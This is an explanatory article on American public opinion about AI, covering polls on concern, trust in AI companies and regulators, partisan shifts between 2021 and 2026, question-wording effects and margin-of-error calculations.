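# Public distrust of AI and the polarised reception of AI safety measures

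## What distrust, polarisation and safety measures mean here

Public distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is a negative expectation about AI systems, the companies that make them or the governments that regulate them. In the United States, most adults have little confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly or that the government will regulate it well. Large majorities also want AI to be handled carefully, but people who hold these views do not necessarily support any particular rule. A person who distrusts AI companies may welcome a law that restrains them, or may suspect that the companies wrote it.

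Polling on the subject is recent. Zhang and Dafoe, at the University of Oxford, reported an early survey in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Of these, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Zhang and Dafoe asked separately whom people trusted to build AI and whom they trusted to manage it in the public interest. 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to manage it, and only 26% had that much confidence in the federal government.

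These respondents thought catastrophe unlikely, and they gave less importance to an AI failure that kills a tenth of humanity than to AI that misjudges its users' values and injures someone. Zhang and Dafoe took this to mean that people discount dangers they think unlikely. They also ran a survey experiment, randomly assigning respondents different texts to measure each text's effect. A text about the risks of an arms race with China slightly lowered support for military AI spending, but a text about AI's threat to humanity had no detectable effect.

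### Five attitudes that polls often run together

Worry about AI's effects is a judgement about what will happen. The polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves them more excited, more concerned, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% both. Those who answered "both" also worry, so the share with some concern is higher than 52%. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, so at least 19% expected job losses without saying they were more concerned than excited.

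Unfavourable feeling is closer to dislike. A March poll of 1,000 registered voters for NBC News (2026) found 26% positive about AI, 46% negative and 27% neutral. That gives AI a net favourability (positive minus negative) of −20, slightly worse than the immigration enforcement agency ICE (−18) and slightly better than the Democratic Party (−22). But the dislike of AI was fairly mild, with only 22% feeling *very* negative about it, compared with 35% for the Democratic Party and 36% for the Republican Party.

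Distrust of AI companies is doubt that they will behave responsibly, and distrust of government as regulator is doubt that it can or will make companies do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives separate figures for the two, from February 2026. It reports that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively, so at least 26% distrusted both. People can also distrust the AI systems themselves, for example by doubting a chatbot's answers, whatever they think of the company that sells it.

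Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and its measurement depends heavily on how the pollster asks. Gallup (2026) asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", which respondents answer in their own words. Pew's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) also used an open question, asking registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Of these voters, 29% named the economy and fewer than 4% named AI. NBC News offered a list of nine issues that did not include AI, so voters could choose AI only by volunteering it.

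By contrast, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. The two results are compatible, because only 2% of voters in the NBC poll put climate change first and 2% put abortion first, so an issue can outrank both and still rank far below the cost of living. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten Americans who voted in November 2026 called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

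One person's attitudes to AI can differ widely from question to question. Suppose a respondent named Dana is a 45-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio. She expects software to take over much of her work, so she tells Pew that she is more concerned than excited. She also uses a chatbot most evenings to help her son with algebra, and tells NBC's interviewer that her feeling towards AI is somewhat positive. She has no confidence in AI companies because she thinks they would release anything that sells. She has a fair amount of confidence in federal regulators because she has dealt with the tax authorities for 20 years and found them competent. When Gallup asks her to name the country's biggest problem, she names grocery prices rather than AI.

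A poll on worry would count Dana as opposed to AI, while a poll on favourability would count her as in favour of it. She would probably back a strict licensing law if someone described one to her, but she probably wouldn't change her vote to get it. Her use of the chatbot predicts neither answer. This fits the warning in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) that what people think, feel and do about something are distinct.

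### Gaps, polarisation and hostility between parties

A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between supporters of two parties on the same question. Polarisation is a gap that widens over time, so showing it requires polls from at least two dates. Pew asked Americans its two questions about confidence in both 2024 and 2026, so the answers can show whether the gap widened. The table gives the shares with little or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

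| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 1 point |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 points |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 16 points |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 points |

Distrust of companies polarised by party. The national figure was 59% in both years because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. The partisan gap in distrust of government shrank slightly and reversed, with Republicans more distrustful under President Biden and Democrats more distrustful under President Trump. The most likely explanation is that people trust a regulator more when their own party runs it. If so, their answers partly reflect who is president rather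 than their views on AI, but data from two years are not enough to confirm this.

Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's side as people or as a group. It can be strong even where the two sides want the same policy. It can affect views on AI through party cues, which are signals from a party or its leader about the party's position. A voter who detests the other party has a reason to reject whatever it endorses, including a safety rule the voter would otherwise like. As of July 2026, party cues on AI were weak. Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with on 12 policy issues. On AI, 51% answered "neither", 22% chose the Democrats and 23% chose the Republicans. The next highest share answering "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit.

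### Safety measures and the camps that argue about them

A safety measure is anything intended to reduce harm from AI. Laws are the most familiar kind, ranging from rules on chatbots for children to licences for the most powerful models. Developers also build limits into models, for example by training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with making a weapon. Companies make voluntary commitments too, and sometimes propose slowing development, usually on condition that competitors do the same.

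Warnings are distinct from safety measures, but they usually come with a demand for one, and people judge the two together. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of leading AI companies signed it. When the people building AI give such a warning, listeners may ask why they keep building it. People raised that question again, forcefully, in the public dispute of September 2026.

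People who say they support "AI safety" may support very different measures. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone endorses but each side defines in its own way. If pollsters ask only whether people favour "AI safety", people who would oppose one another's bills will all say yes.

Five camps do most of the public arguing. The descriptions below draw largely on Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists that covers events up to December 2025. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the safety camp.

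- AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build and sell the models. They differ over regulation, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded over safety concerns, attracts both hope and charges of hypocrisy.
- AI safety advocates are researchers, organisations and campaigners who press for measures against severe harm from advanced AI. Their central concern is catastrophic risk: mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The movement grew out of online forums and the effective altruism community, and widened after 2022 to include eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.
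- Critics focused on present-day harms, among them the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, point to biased systems, exploited data workers and copied creative work. Many of them think talk of extinction draws attention away from all this, a division that Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, also places near the centre of the debate.
- Opponents of regulation, such as the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, argue that delay costs lives and discoveries. They also fear regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain.
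- Populists of left and right distrust the technology industry as a concentration of wealth and power. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren belong on the left of this group and the broadcaster Steve Bannon on the right, where child safety and religious values weigh more. In July 2025 they found themselves on the same side against a plan to penalise states that regulate AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

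These are camps of activists, executives and politicians. Dana belongs to none of them, and on a given evening might agree with three.

### Samples and margins of error

Nearly every figure about public opinion comes from a sample, and pollsters obtain samples in two ways. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the whole population. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew does this. Pew posts letters to random households from a postal address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. Panel members answer surveys online or by telephone. The telephone option matters for polls about AI because an online-only survey misses some of the people who use technology least.

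A sample that starts out random becomes less so as people decline to join or drop out. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 87% of the panel members it approached took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who ignored the original invitation or later left the panel. Pew partly corrects for this by weighting, which gives more influence to respondents from groups that the sample under-represents. Weighting works only for known characteristics, so it cannot correct for a trait nobody has measured, such as general suspicion of institutions, which may well make people more likely to ignore the invitation.

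A volunteer sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments. YouGov's panels are an example. The pollster selects and weights the volunteers to resemble the population, but no one knows how likely any given person was to be included, so a margin of error depends on the assumption that the weighting worked. Volunteer samples work better for survey experiments, because the researcher randomly assigns the texts within the sample. The comparison between groups is then fair even if the sample is a little unusual.

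The margin of error expresses the luck of the draw. Under the usual 95% standard, if a pollster repeated the survey many times, the range from the estimate minus the margin to the estimate plus the margin would contain the true value about 95% of the time. For the difference between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, the formula is

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving an answer in each group and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each. Suppose a poll reaches 500 Democrats, of whom 60% favour a law, and 500 Republicans, of whom 50% do. The terms under the root are 0.24/500 and 0.25/500, which sum to 0.00098. The root of that is about 0.0313, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.061, or 6.1 points. The 10-point gap could plausibly be anything from 4 to 16. The margin for a single share among all 1,000 people would be about 3.1 points, half as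 large, and that is the figure news reports usually print.

Weighting makes the true margin of error larger. For the 5,119 people in Pew's February survey, the simple formula for one share gives 1.4 points, but Pew accounts for weighting and reports 1.6. NBC News reports 3.10 points for its 1,000 voters, which is exactly what the simple formula gives, so its margin leaves out any effect of weighting. Increasing the 6.1 points in the example by the same proportion as Pew's brings it to about 7.

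None of this accounts for error from question wording. In 2021 Pew began its question on concern and excitement by explaining what AI programs do, but it later dropped the explanation. The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited was 37% before the change and 38% after. This suggests the wording had little effect, although a real shift in opinion could have offset an effect of the new wording.

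Polarisation is harder to establish than a gap because it is a change in a gap, so the estimate carries the sampling error of four groups. If two polls like the one in the example each have a margin of 6.1 points on the gap, the margin on the change between them is about 8.7, and a rise in the measured gap from 5 points to 12 could be due to sampling error alone. Pew's samples are much bigger. Assuming 2,000 supporters of each party in each year, the margin on the 11-point widening of the gap in distrust of companies is a little over 4 points, or about 5 after allowing for weighting.

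## National polls on how Americans feel about AI

Pew Research Center has asked Americans how concerned or excited they are about AI six times since 2021, making this one of the longest national records of feeling about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) includes the whole series.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
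|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, and chatbots became headline news during those months. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose 14 points, while the share who were equally concerned and excited fell ten points and the share who were more excited fell five. These net changes don't show which individuals changed their minds.

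Concern has barely moved since, except among adults under 30, where it has kept climbing. The June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the movements in overall concern between 50% and 52% could easily be chance. Excitement has halved since 2021.

Two other pollsters found more recent changes. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a steeper rise in the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of that rise probably came from people who previously had no view, because the share without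 an opinion fell from 18% to 11%.

Pew's question may not capture growing worry among people who were already concerned. Someone who was more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer in 2026, even if they had become much more worried. Americans are clearly more negative about AI than they were in 2022. The evidence that they became even more negative in the past year is weaker because it depends on the Gallup and Quinnipiac questions.

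Two national polls taken eight months apart in 2026 found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were unsure. In October, after a month of public argument over safety warnings, 64% said "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, as reported by Bull (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In the Pew survey, 40% also expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one.

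### Growing use without growing trust

In the same February survey, 49% of adults said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The real increase was probably larger, because Pew used to ask whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which included those who tried one once and gave up. Pew now asks whether they "ever use" one. Of all adults, 24% use a chatbot every day.

Other measures also show AI use rising. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Estimates of how many people use AI vary. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found 56% using AI at least weekly in October, while YouGov (2026) found 37% in the spring. Part of the difference may come from the six months between the polls, and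 part from what people count as using AI. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and many of them may not think of that as using an AI tool.

Online samples may also overstate AI use. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) weighted its online volunteer sample by internet use, among other things, to reduce this problem.

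In Pew's figures, concern about AI rose before use did, although the two are often described as rising together. Concern had already jumped to 52% in 2023, when only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. By 2026 the share using it was 44%, and concern was still 52%. Bad experiences with chatbots are therefore unlikely to explain most of the jump. News coverage and what people heard from others are more plausible causes, although Pew's question can't confirm either. In the Quinnipiac polls, use and expected harm both rose over the same 11 months, and the share who had used AI to research a topic went from 37% to 51%.

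Differences in who uses AI partly explain how it can be both widely used and widely disliked. Navigator found that 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI use it. If that means weekly use, these users make up about 16% of all adults. For 56% of all adults to use AI weekly, roughly 73% of those without an unfavourable view must do so. Most weekly users would therefore be people who don't dislike AI.

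Many people use AI without much trust in it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, and 27% said they had never used AI tools. Even if all the non-users were among the distrustful, close to half of adults have used AI and trust its information no more than some of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction "striking" and said that Americans were adopting AI with "deep hesitation, not deep trust". He may be overstating the contradiction, because only 27% of adults chose "hardly ever". The rest of the 76% chose "only some of the time", which is a reasonable opinion of a tool that is often right and sometimes wrong.

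Researchers and their data suggest several reasons why people use something they distrust:

- **The benefits are personal and the feared harms are mostly public.** In Pew's survey 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, which means about six in ten users notice a gain. The same person can expect AI to damage the job market or the news.
- **People trust AI with some tasks and not others.** YouGov found that 47% trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trust it that much to make ethical decisions. Looking something up doesn't require the second kind of trust.
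- **They keep a person involved.** Quinnipiac asked how people would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 81% still wanted both, and only 3% wanted the AI alone.
- **Knowing more about AI does not reliably reassure people.** Among those who told Quinnipiac they know a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who know hardly anything. The knowledgeable group was also much more excited (44% against 12%).

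*People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) quotes researchers at the research firm Verasight, who predict that Americans will go on "using AI while quietly wondering if they should" until developers deal with concerns about trustworthiness, privacy and social responsibility. Some people may have little choice about using it, since 38% of employed adults told Pew they use chatbots for tasks at work, and some of their employers presumably expect it.

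No one has tested these explanations against each other. That would require following the same people over time, or giving a randomly chosen group access to AI and measuring how their opinions change, and the polls described here did neither.

### What wording does to the result

Of the reputable polls available in 2026, one showed Americans evenly split on AI and another showed critics outnumbering supporters by more than four to one. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos, with results between those two. The table compares it with five others. The "neither" column includes middle answers, "not sure" and no answer, and YouGov's row totals more than 100% because of rounding.

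| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Positive | Neither | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October | AI, favourably or unfavourably | 46% | 9% | 45% |
| ABC News, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 42% | 1% | 57% |
| YouGov, March–April | AI's effects on society | 31% | 25% | 46% |
| NBC News, March | Their own feelings towards AI | 26% | 28% | 46% |
| Pew Research Center, February | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 44% | 40% |
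| Gallup, 2026 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 9% | 52% | 39% |

The positive share varies by 37 points across the polls and the negative share by only 18. Most of this variation comes from whether and how each poll offered a middle answer. Gallup offered "equal amounts of harm and good", which sounds sensible, and half the respondents chose it. Pew offered "equally positive and negative". ABC offered no middle answer, so people with mixed views had to pick a side. ABC's positive and negative shares are each 11 points higher than in YouGov's result for society, as if YouGov's undecided respondents had split evenly.

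These polls also differ in date, sample and subject, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. The NBC poll allows a cleaner comparison because the same voters also answered a question with no neutral option, on whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. 57% said yes and 34% said no. So at least 11% of voters have no negative feeling towards AI but think its risks outweigh its benefits.

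Navigator's even split in October differs from the other polls' results. Its negative share is almost the same as NBC's, but its positive share is 20 points higher, so Navigator's lack of a neutral option would explain the result only if nearly all of NBC's neutral voters leaned favourable. Answers to NBC's second question suggest they don't. In September Navigator had found 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable, which is much closer to ABC's figures. One poll isn't enough to tell whether the October result was a real improvement, a passing reaction to the month's news or partly an unusual sample.

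The polls also differ in that Navigator asked about AI in general and ABC asked about its effect on society. People asked for a general impression may think of the chatbot that fixed their spreadsheet. When ABC asked separately about respondents' own lives, the split was 50% good and 49% bad, close to Navigator's. Dana, the bookkeeper from Ohio, could truthfully tell Navigator that she views AI favourably and tell ABC that it is bad for society.

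All three polls that asked about both society and the respondent (ABC, Pew and YouGov) found people less negative about AI's effect on their own lives, but the polls differ on whether more people see that effect as good or bad. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected the reverse, far more negative than ABC's result. This may be partly because ABC asked whether AI *is* good or bad for people, while Quinnipiac asked what it *will* do. Pew, which also asked about the future, found 31% expecting a negative impact on themselves and 23% a positive one.

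The results of Pew's main question also depend on its wording. If people who feel equally concerned and excited are counted in both groups, 89% have some concern and 46% some excitement. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found 80% at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% of adults were both. When YouGov let people choose as many words as they liked for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", the most popular word, while 47% chose "concerned", 38% "sceptical" and 23% "scared".

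Each poll supports a different claim. Pew's is the best evidence of change over time, because its question has barely changed. NBC's shows that more voters dislike AI than like it, but only 22% feel very negative, which doesn't support the "really hate" in Angelo's headline. ABC's shows that a majority think AI is bad for society when they have to choose, and that far more people think it extremely bad (17%) than extremely good (2%). Navigator's October poll is evidence that many people have a broadly favourable impression of AI, but not that the country has settled into an even split.

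### Jobs, personal data and other fears

Fear of job loss is among the most common worries about AI and has grown more widespread. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

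People are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. YouGov found that 64% of adults expected fewer jobs in the country, but only 41% of employed people expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. Quinnipiac found a similar difference. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics there, said that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. Both expectations can be reasonable, since a nurse might expect call centres to cut staff and her own hospital to keep hiring. But workers are becoming more worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% the year before.

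Fears about personal data are just as widespread. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make that information more secure. ABC asked people to rate a list of risks, and the one they most often rated high was AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), followed by the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). A third (33%) saw a high risk of human extinction.

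That last figure is also sensitive to wording. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 77% of Americans were concerned that AI *could* pose a threat to humanity. People can easily be concerned about a possibility without rating it a high risk, and "a threat to humanity" could mean many things short of extinction. Advocates and opponents who disagree about whether the public fears catastrophe will therefore quote different figures, either this 77% or the 67% who did not rate extinction a high risk.

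Lists like ABC's show which fears people endorse when a pollster names them, but not which fears cause the general dislike of AI. Someone who already disliked AI may agree with every risk on the list, and someone else may worry about hacking just as they did before chatbots were widely known.

### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

Americans think worse of AI companies than of the technology. In closely contested congressional districts in July 2026, 23% viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). Navigator's national figures for AI itself were 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable. The gap is large, though the districts don't represent the whole country. Gallup found that 27% of adults trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. "Businesses" includes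 any bank or shop that uses AI as well as the firms that develop it. AI is among the least trusted industries tracked by the polling company Morning Consult, according to Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report*.

In YouGov interviews conducted by an AI, 32% of participants talked about corporate responsibility, including profit motives and transparency, mostly in negative terms. People willing to be interviewed by an AI are probably more comfortable with the technology than most, so their doubts about the companies are notable.

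Opinions of individual AI leaders are harder to measure because few people know who they are. In October 2026, Navigator found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Those with an opinion leaned against both Altman (13% favourable, 22% unfavourable) and Amodei (6% favourable, 12% unfavourable). Elon Musk (36% to 56%) and Mark Zuckerberg (27% to 53%) are much better known, but people had opinions about them long before they became AI executives, so their ratings are weak evidence of trust in AI.

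*Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports much harsher figures from a poll of people aged 18 to 34. In that poll, 69% said they don't trust Altman to act responsibly on AI, and 81% said the same of Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir. Karp is not widely known. If most of the country has no opinion even of Altman, many of these young people probably meant that they had no particular reason to trust someone they didn't know, rather than that they had heard about him and judged him untrustworthy.

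For its *AI Trust Report 2026*, Morning Consult asked people whether they agreed with a series of positive statements about US AI companies. One described the companies' leaders, as a group rather than by name, as "generally credible and trustworthy". According to a summary on the website mythos.one, 12% agreed. That figure is second-hand, and people who didn't agree don't necessarily distrust the leaders, but it suggests that very few Americans start out inclined to believe what AI executives tell them. The statements with the most agreement were about usefulness, such as help with finding information and with scientific research.

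### Low salience in late 2025

Despite this distrust, AI was not most voters' top concern in late 2025. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters that autumn to name the most important issue in their own words. The economy came first with 41%, followed by politics (21%), immigration (13%), social issues (7%), healthcare (6%), foreign policy (3%) and climate (2%). All other subjects, including AI, made up the remaining 7% or so.

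Asking voters directly about AI gives a very different impression. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. It is easy for respondents to agree, since they don't have to weigh AI against grocery prices or rent. The question also combines AI with protecting jobs, which most people would support anyway. The result is fair evidence that voters would welcome a plan, but not that they would choose a candidate for having one.

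## Polls by party and ideology in the United States

In 2021 Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. By late 2026 Democrats worried more on most poll questions, because their concern had grown and Republican concern had eased.

Pew's long-running question on whether people are more concerned or excited about AI covers the first half of that change. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share was 59% in 2023 and 50% in June 2025. It must have been in the mid-40s in 2021, since the national figure was 37%.

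Concern rose by about 15 points in both parties when chatbots became headline news, and the Republican figure stayed roughly 13 points higher. The gap closed over the next two years, as concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats. The national figure barely changed in that time, so neither shift was visible in it. The steady 52% that Pew Research Center found nationally in June 2026 therefore doesn't show that the parties were still level.

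Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too fast, but polls differ on the size of the gap. In a YouGov (2026) poll for the *Economist* that ended on 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives 76% and 54% for the AP-NORC poll of late September, a gap of 22 points. If the AP-NORC sample of 2,140 included about 850 supporters of each party, the margin of error on its gap is about 6 points after allowing for weighting, so chance can't explain most of that gap.

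The gap between the parties probably widened, but the apparent 17-point increase over four months is not a reliable measure of how much, because results can differ widely between pollsters. Even YouGov's own results varied, with 71% of all Americans saying "too fast" in early May, on a similar question, and 65% three weeks later. A real widening is plausible because September brought a public dispute over safety warnings in which President Trump attacked the people giving them, which could well have moved his supporters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found its volunteers far apart that month on a different question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. Measuring the change would require one pollster to ask the same question before and after.

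Differences by ideology resemble those by party. In a Fox News poll reported in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Majorities of both liberals and conservatives chose caution, but liberals were more likely to do so. The mention of China may have widened the difference, because Republicans give more weight than Democrats to competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders of the Associated Press report from the AP-NORC poll. Most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so a breakdown by ideology alone can't show whether ideology matters separately from party. Pollsters would have to compare people within the same party, such as liberal and moderate Democrats.

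### Confidence and control of the White House

The largest change is in trust in the government to regulate AI. In Pew's 2024 survey, under President Biden, distrust was 16 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In February 2026, under President Trump, it was 13 points higher among Democrats, a swing of 29 points. The gap in distrust of AI companies swung by 13 points in the same direction. Both swings are well beyond the sampling error of about 5 points.

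If the only cause were that people trust a regulator more when their own party runs it, and if control of the White House mattered equally to both parties, Democratic distrust should have risen by as much as Republican distrust fell. In fact it rose by 20 points while Republican distrust fell by 9. One way to account for this is to suppose that everyone's distrust rose by some shared amount *s*, and that losing or gaining the White House moved each party by a further amount *p* in opposite directions:

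s + p = 20 and s − p = −9, so s = 5.5 and p = 14.5

On this account, having one's own party in power adds 14 or 15 points of confidence, and confidence across the country fell by 5 or 6. Those numbers are plausible, and the national share lacking confidence did rise from 62% to 67%. But two equations with two unknowns will fit almost any pair of results, so the arithmetic illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it. The explanation also doesn't account for most of the distrust, since more than half of Democrats lacked confidence in Biden's government on AI and 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in Trump's.

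The timing of the reversal is better evidence. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did. The wording differs from Pew's confidence question, so the percentages aren't comparable, but Republicans had already become the more trusting party.

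In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) found a similar but earlier crossover. Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, built an automated system that has surveyed 11 American volunteers every day since April 2024. They say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and he scores the answers from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026 he had 8,551 responses. Average support has been higher among Republicans than among Democrats since December 2024, between Trump's election and his inauguration.

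The timing of the crossover counts against explanations based on what Trump's second administration did about AI, because the administration had not yet begun. This evidence is not very strong, though. Eleven people a day is only about 330 a month across the parties, so the true crossover could have come somewhat earlier or later. Support in the whole sample then began to fall around April 2025. It averaged 0.99 in the first 30 days of the project and 0.46 in the last 30, which is still on the favourable side of zero.

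Jones himself offers the White House explanation only as a hypothesis, and several others remain.

- People may be judging the policy rather than the party. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes Trump's approach to AI as "all-gas, no-brakes", and a Democrat who wants brakes has reason to lose confidence in him whatever his party. Democrats' views of the European Union fit this. In March 2025, 54% of them trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with a third of Republicans, and the EU had by then passed its AI Act, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out. But Democrats may simply like the EU more.
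- Democrats may be reacting to particular executives. Jones suggests that Elon Musk's growing association with AI may have worried them, and that the commercial success of AI may have appealed to Republicans. Either would explain the change in trust in companies better than the change in trust in government.
- Young adults lean Democratic, and their concern about AI has risen faster than anyone else's, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. This can explain only a little. Suppose people under 30 make up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans. A 16-point rise among them alone would add 4 points to Democratic concern and 2.4 to Republican concern, a difference of 1.6 points.
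- Some people may have changed party rather than changed their minds. If Republicans who dislike Trump's handling of AI stop calling themselves Republicans, distrust among the remaining Republicans falls even though no individual has become more trusting.

Which party holds the White House probably explains much of the swing in views of government, since the swing was large and came early. This explanation is less convincing for views of companies, because no party runs them. The next change of president will be a natural test of the explanation, and experiments that vary the party cue can test it sooner.

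### The reputations of AI companies

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of well-known companies, shows party differences over particular firms. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said big technology companies had leaned left in its polling for a decade and all the AI firms except Anthropic had now shifted to the right.

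Anthropic came 15th in the ranking, far above OpenAI at 68th, and had a party gap of only 1 point. Early in 2026 it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The small party gap therefore suggests that Republicans do not simply take their view of AI companies from Trump. But Harris asks people to rate only companies they say they know, and people who know Anthropic are unusual. It also collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, perhaps before many people had heard about the dispute.

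The samples are also small. Axios (2026) reports about 325 ratings per company, which might mean 130 from each party. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on a party gap is about 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap is well above that, but Anthropic's true gap could easily be 5 points. Harris also revised its scoring formula in 2026, dropping attributes such as "values" and "good causes" and adding "relevance". The revision changed company scores by an average of only 0.1 points, but that average doesn't show how it affected the gap between Republican and Democratic scores.

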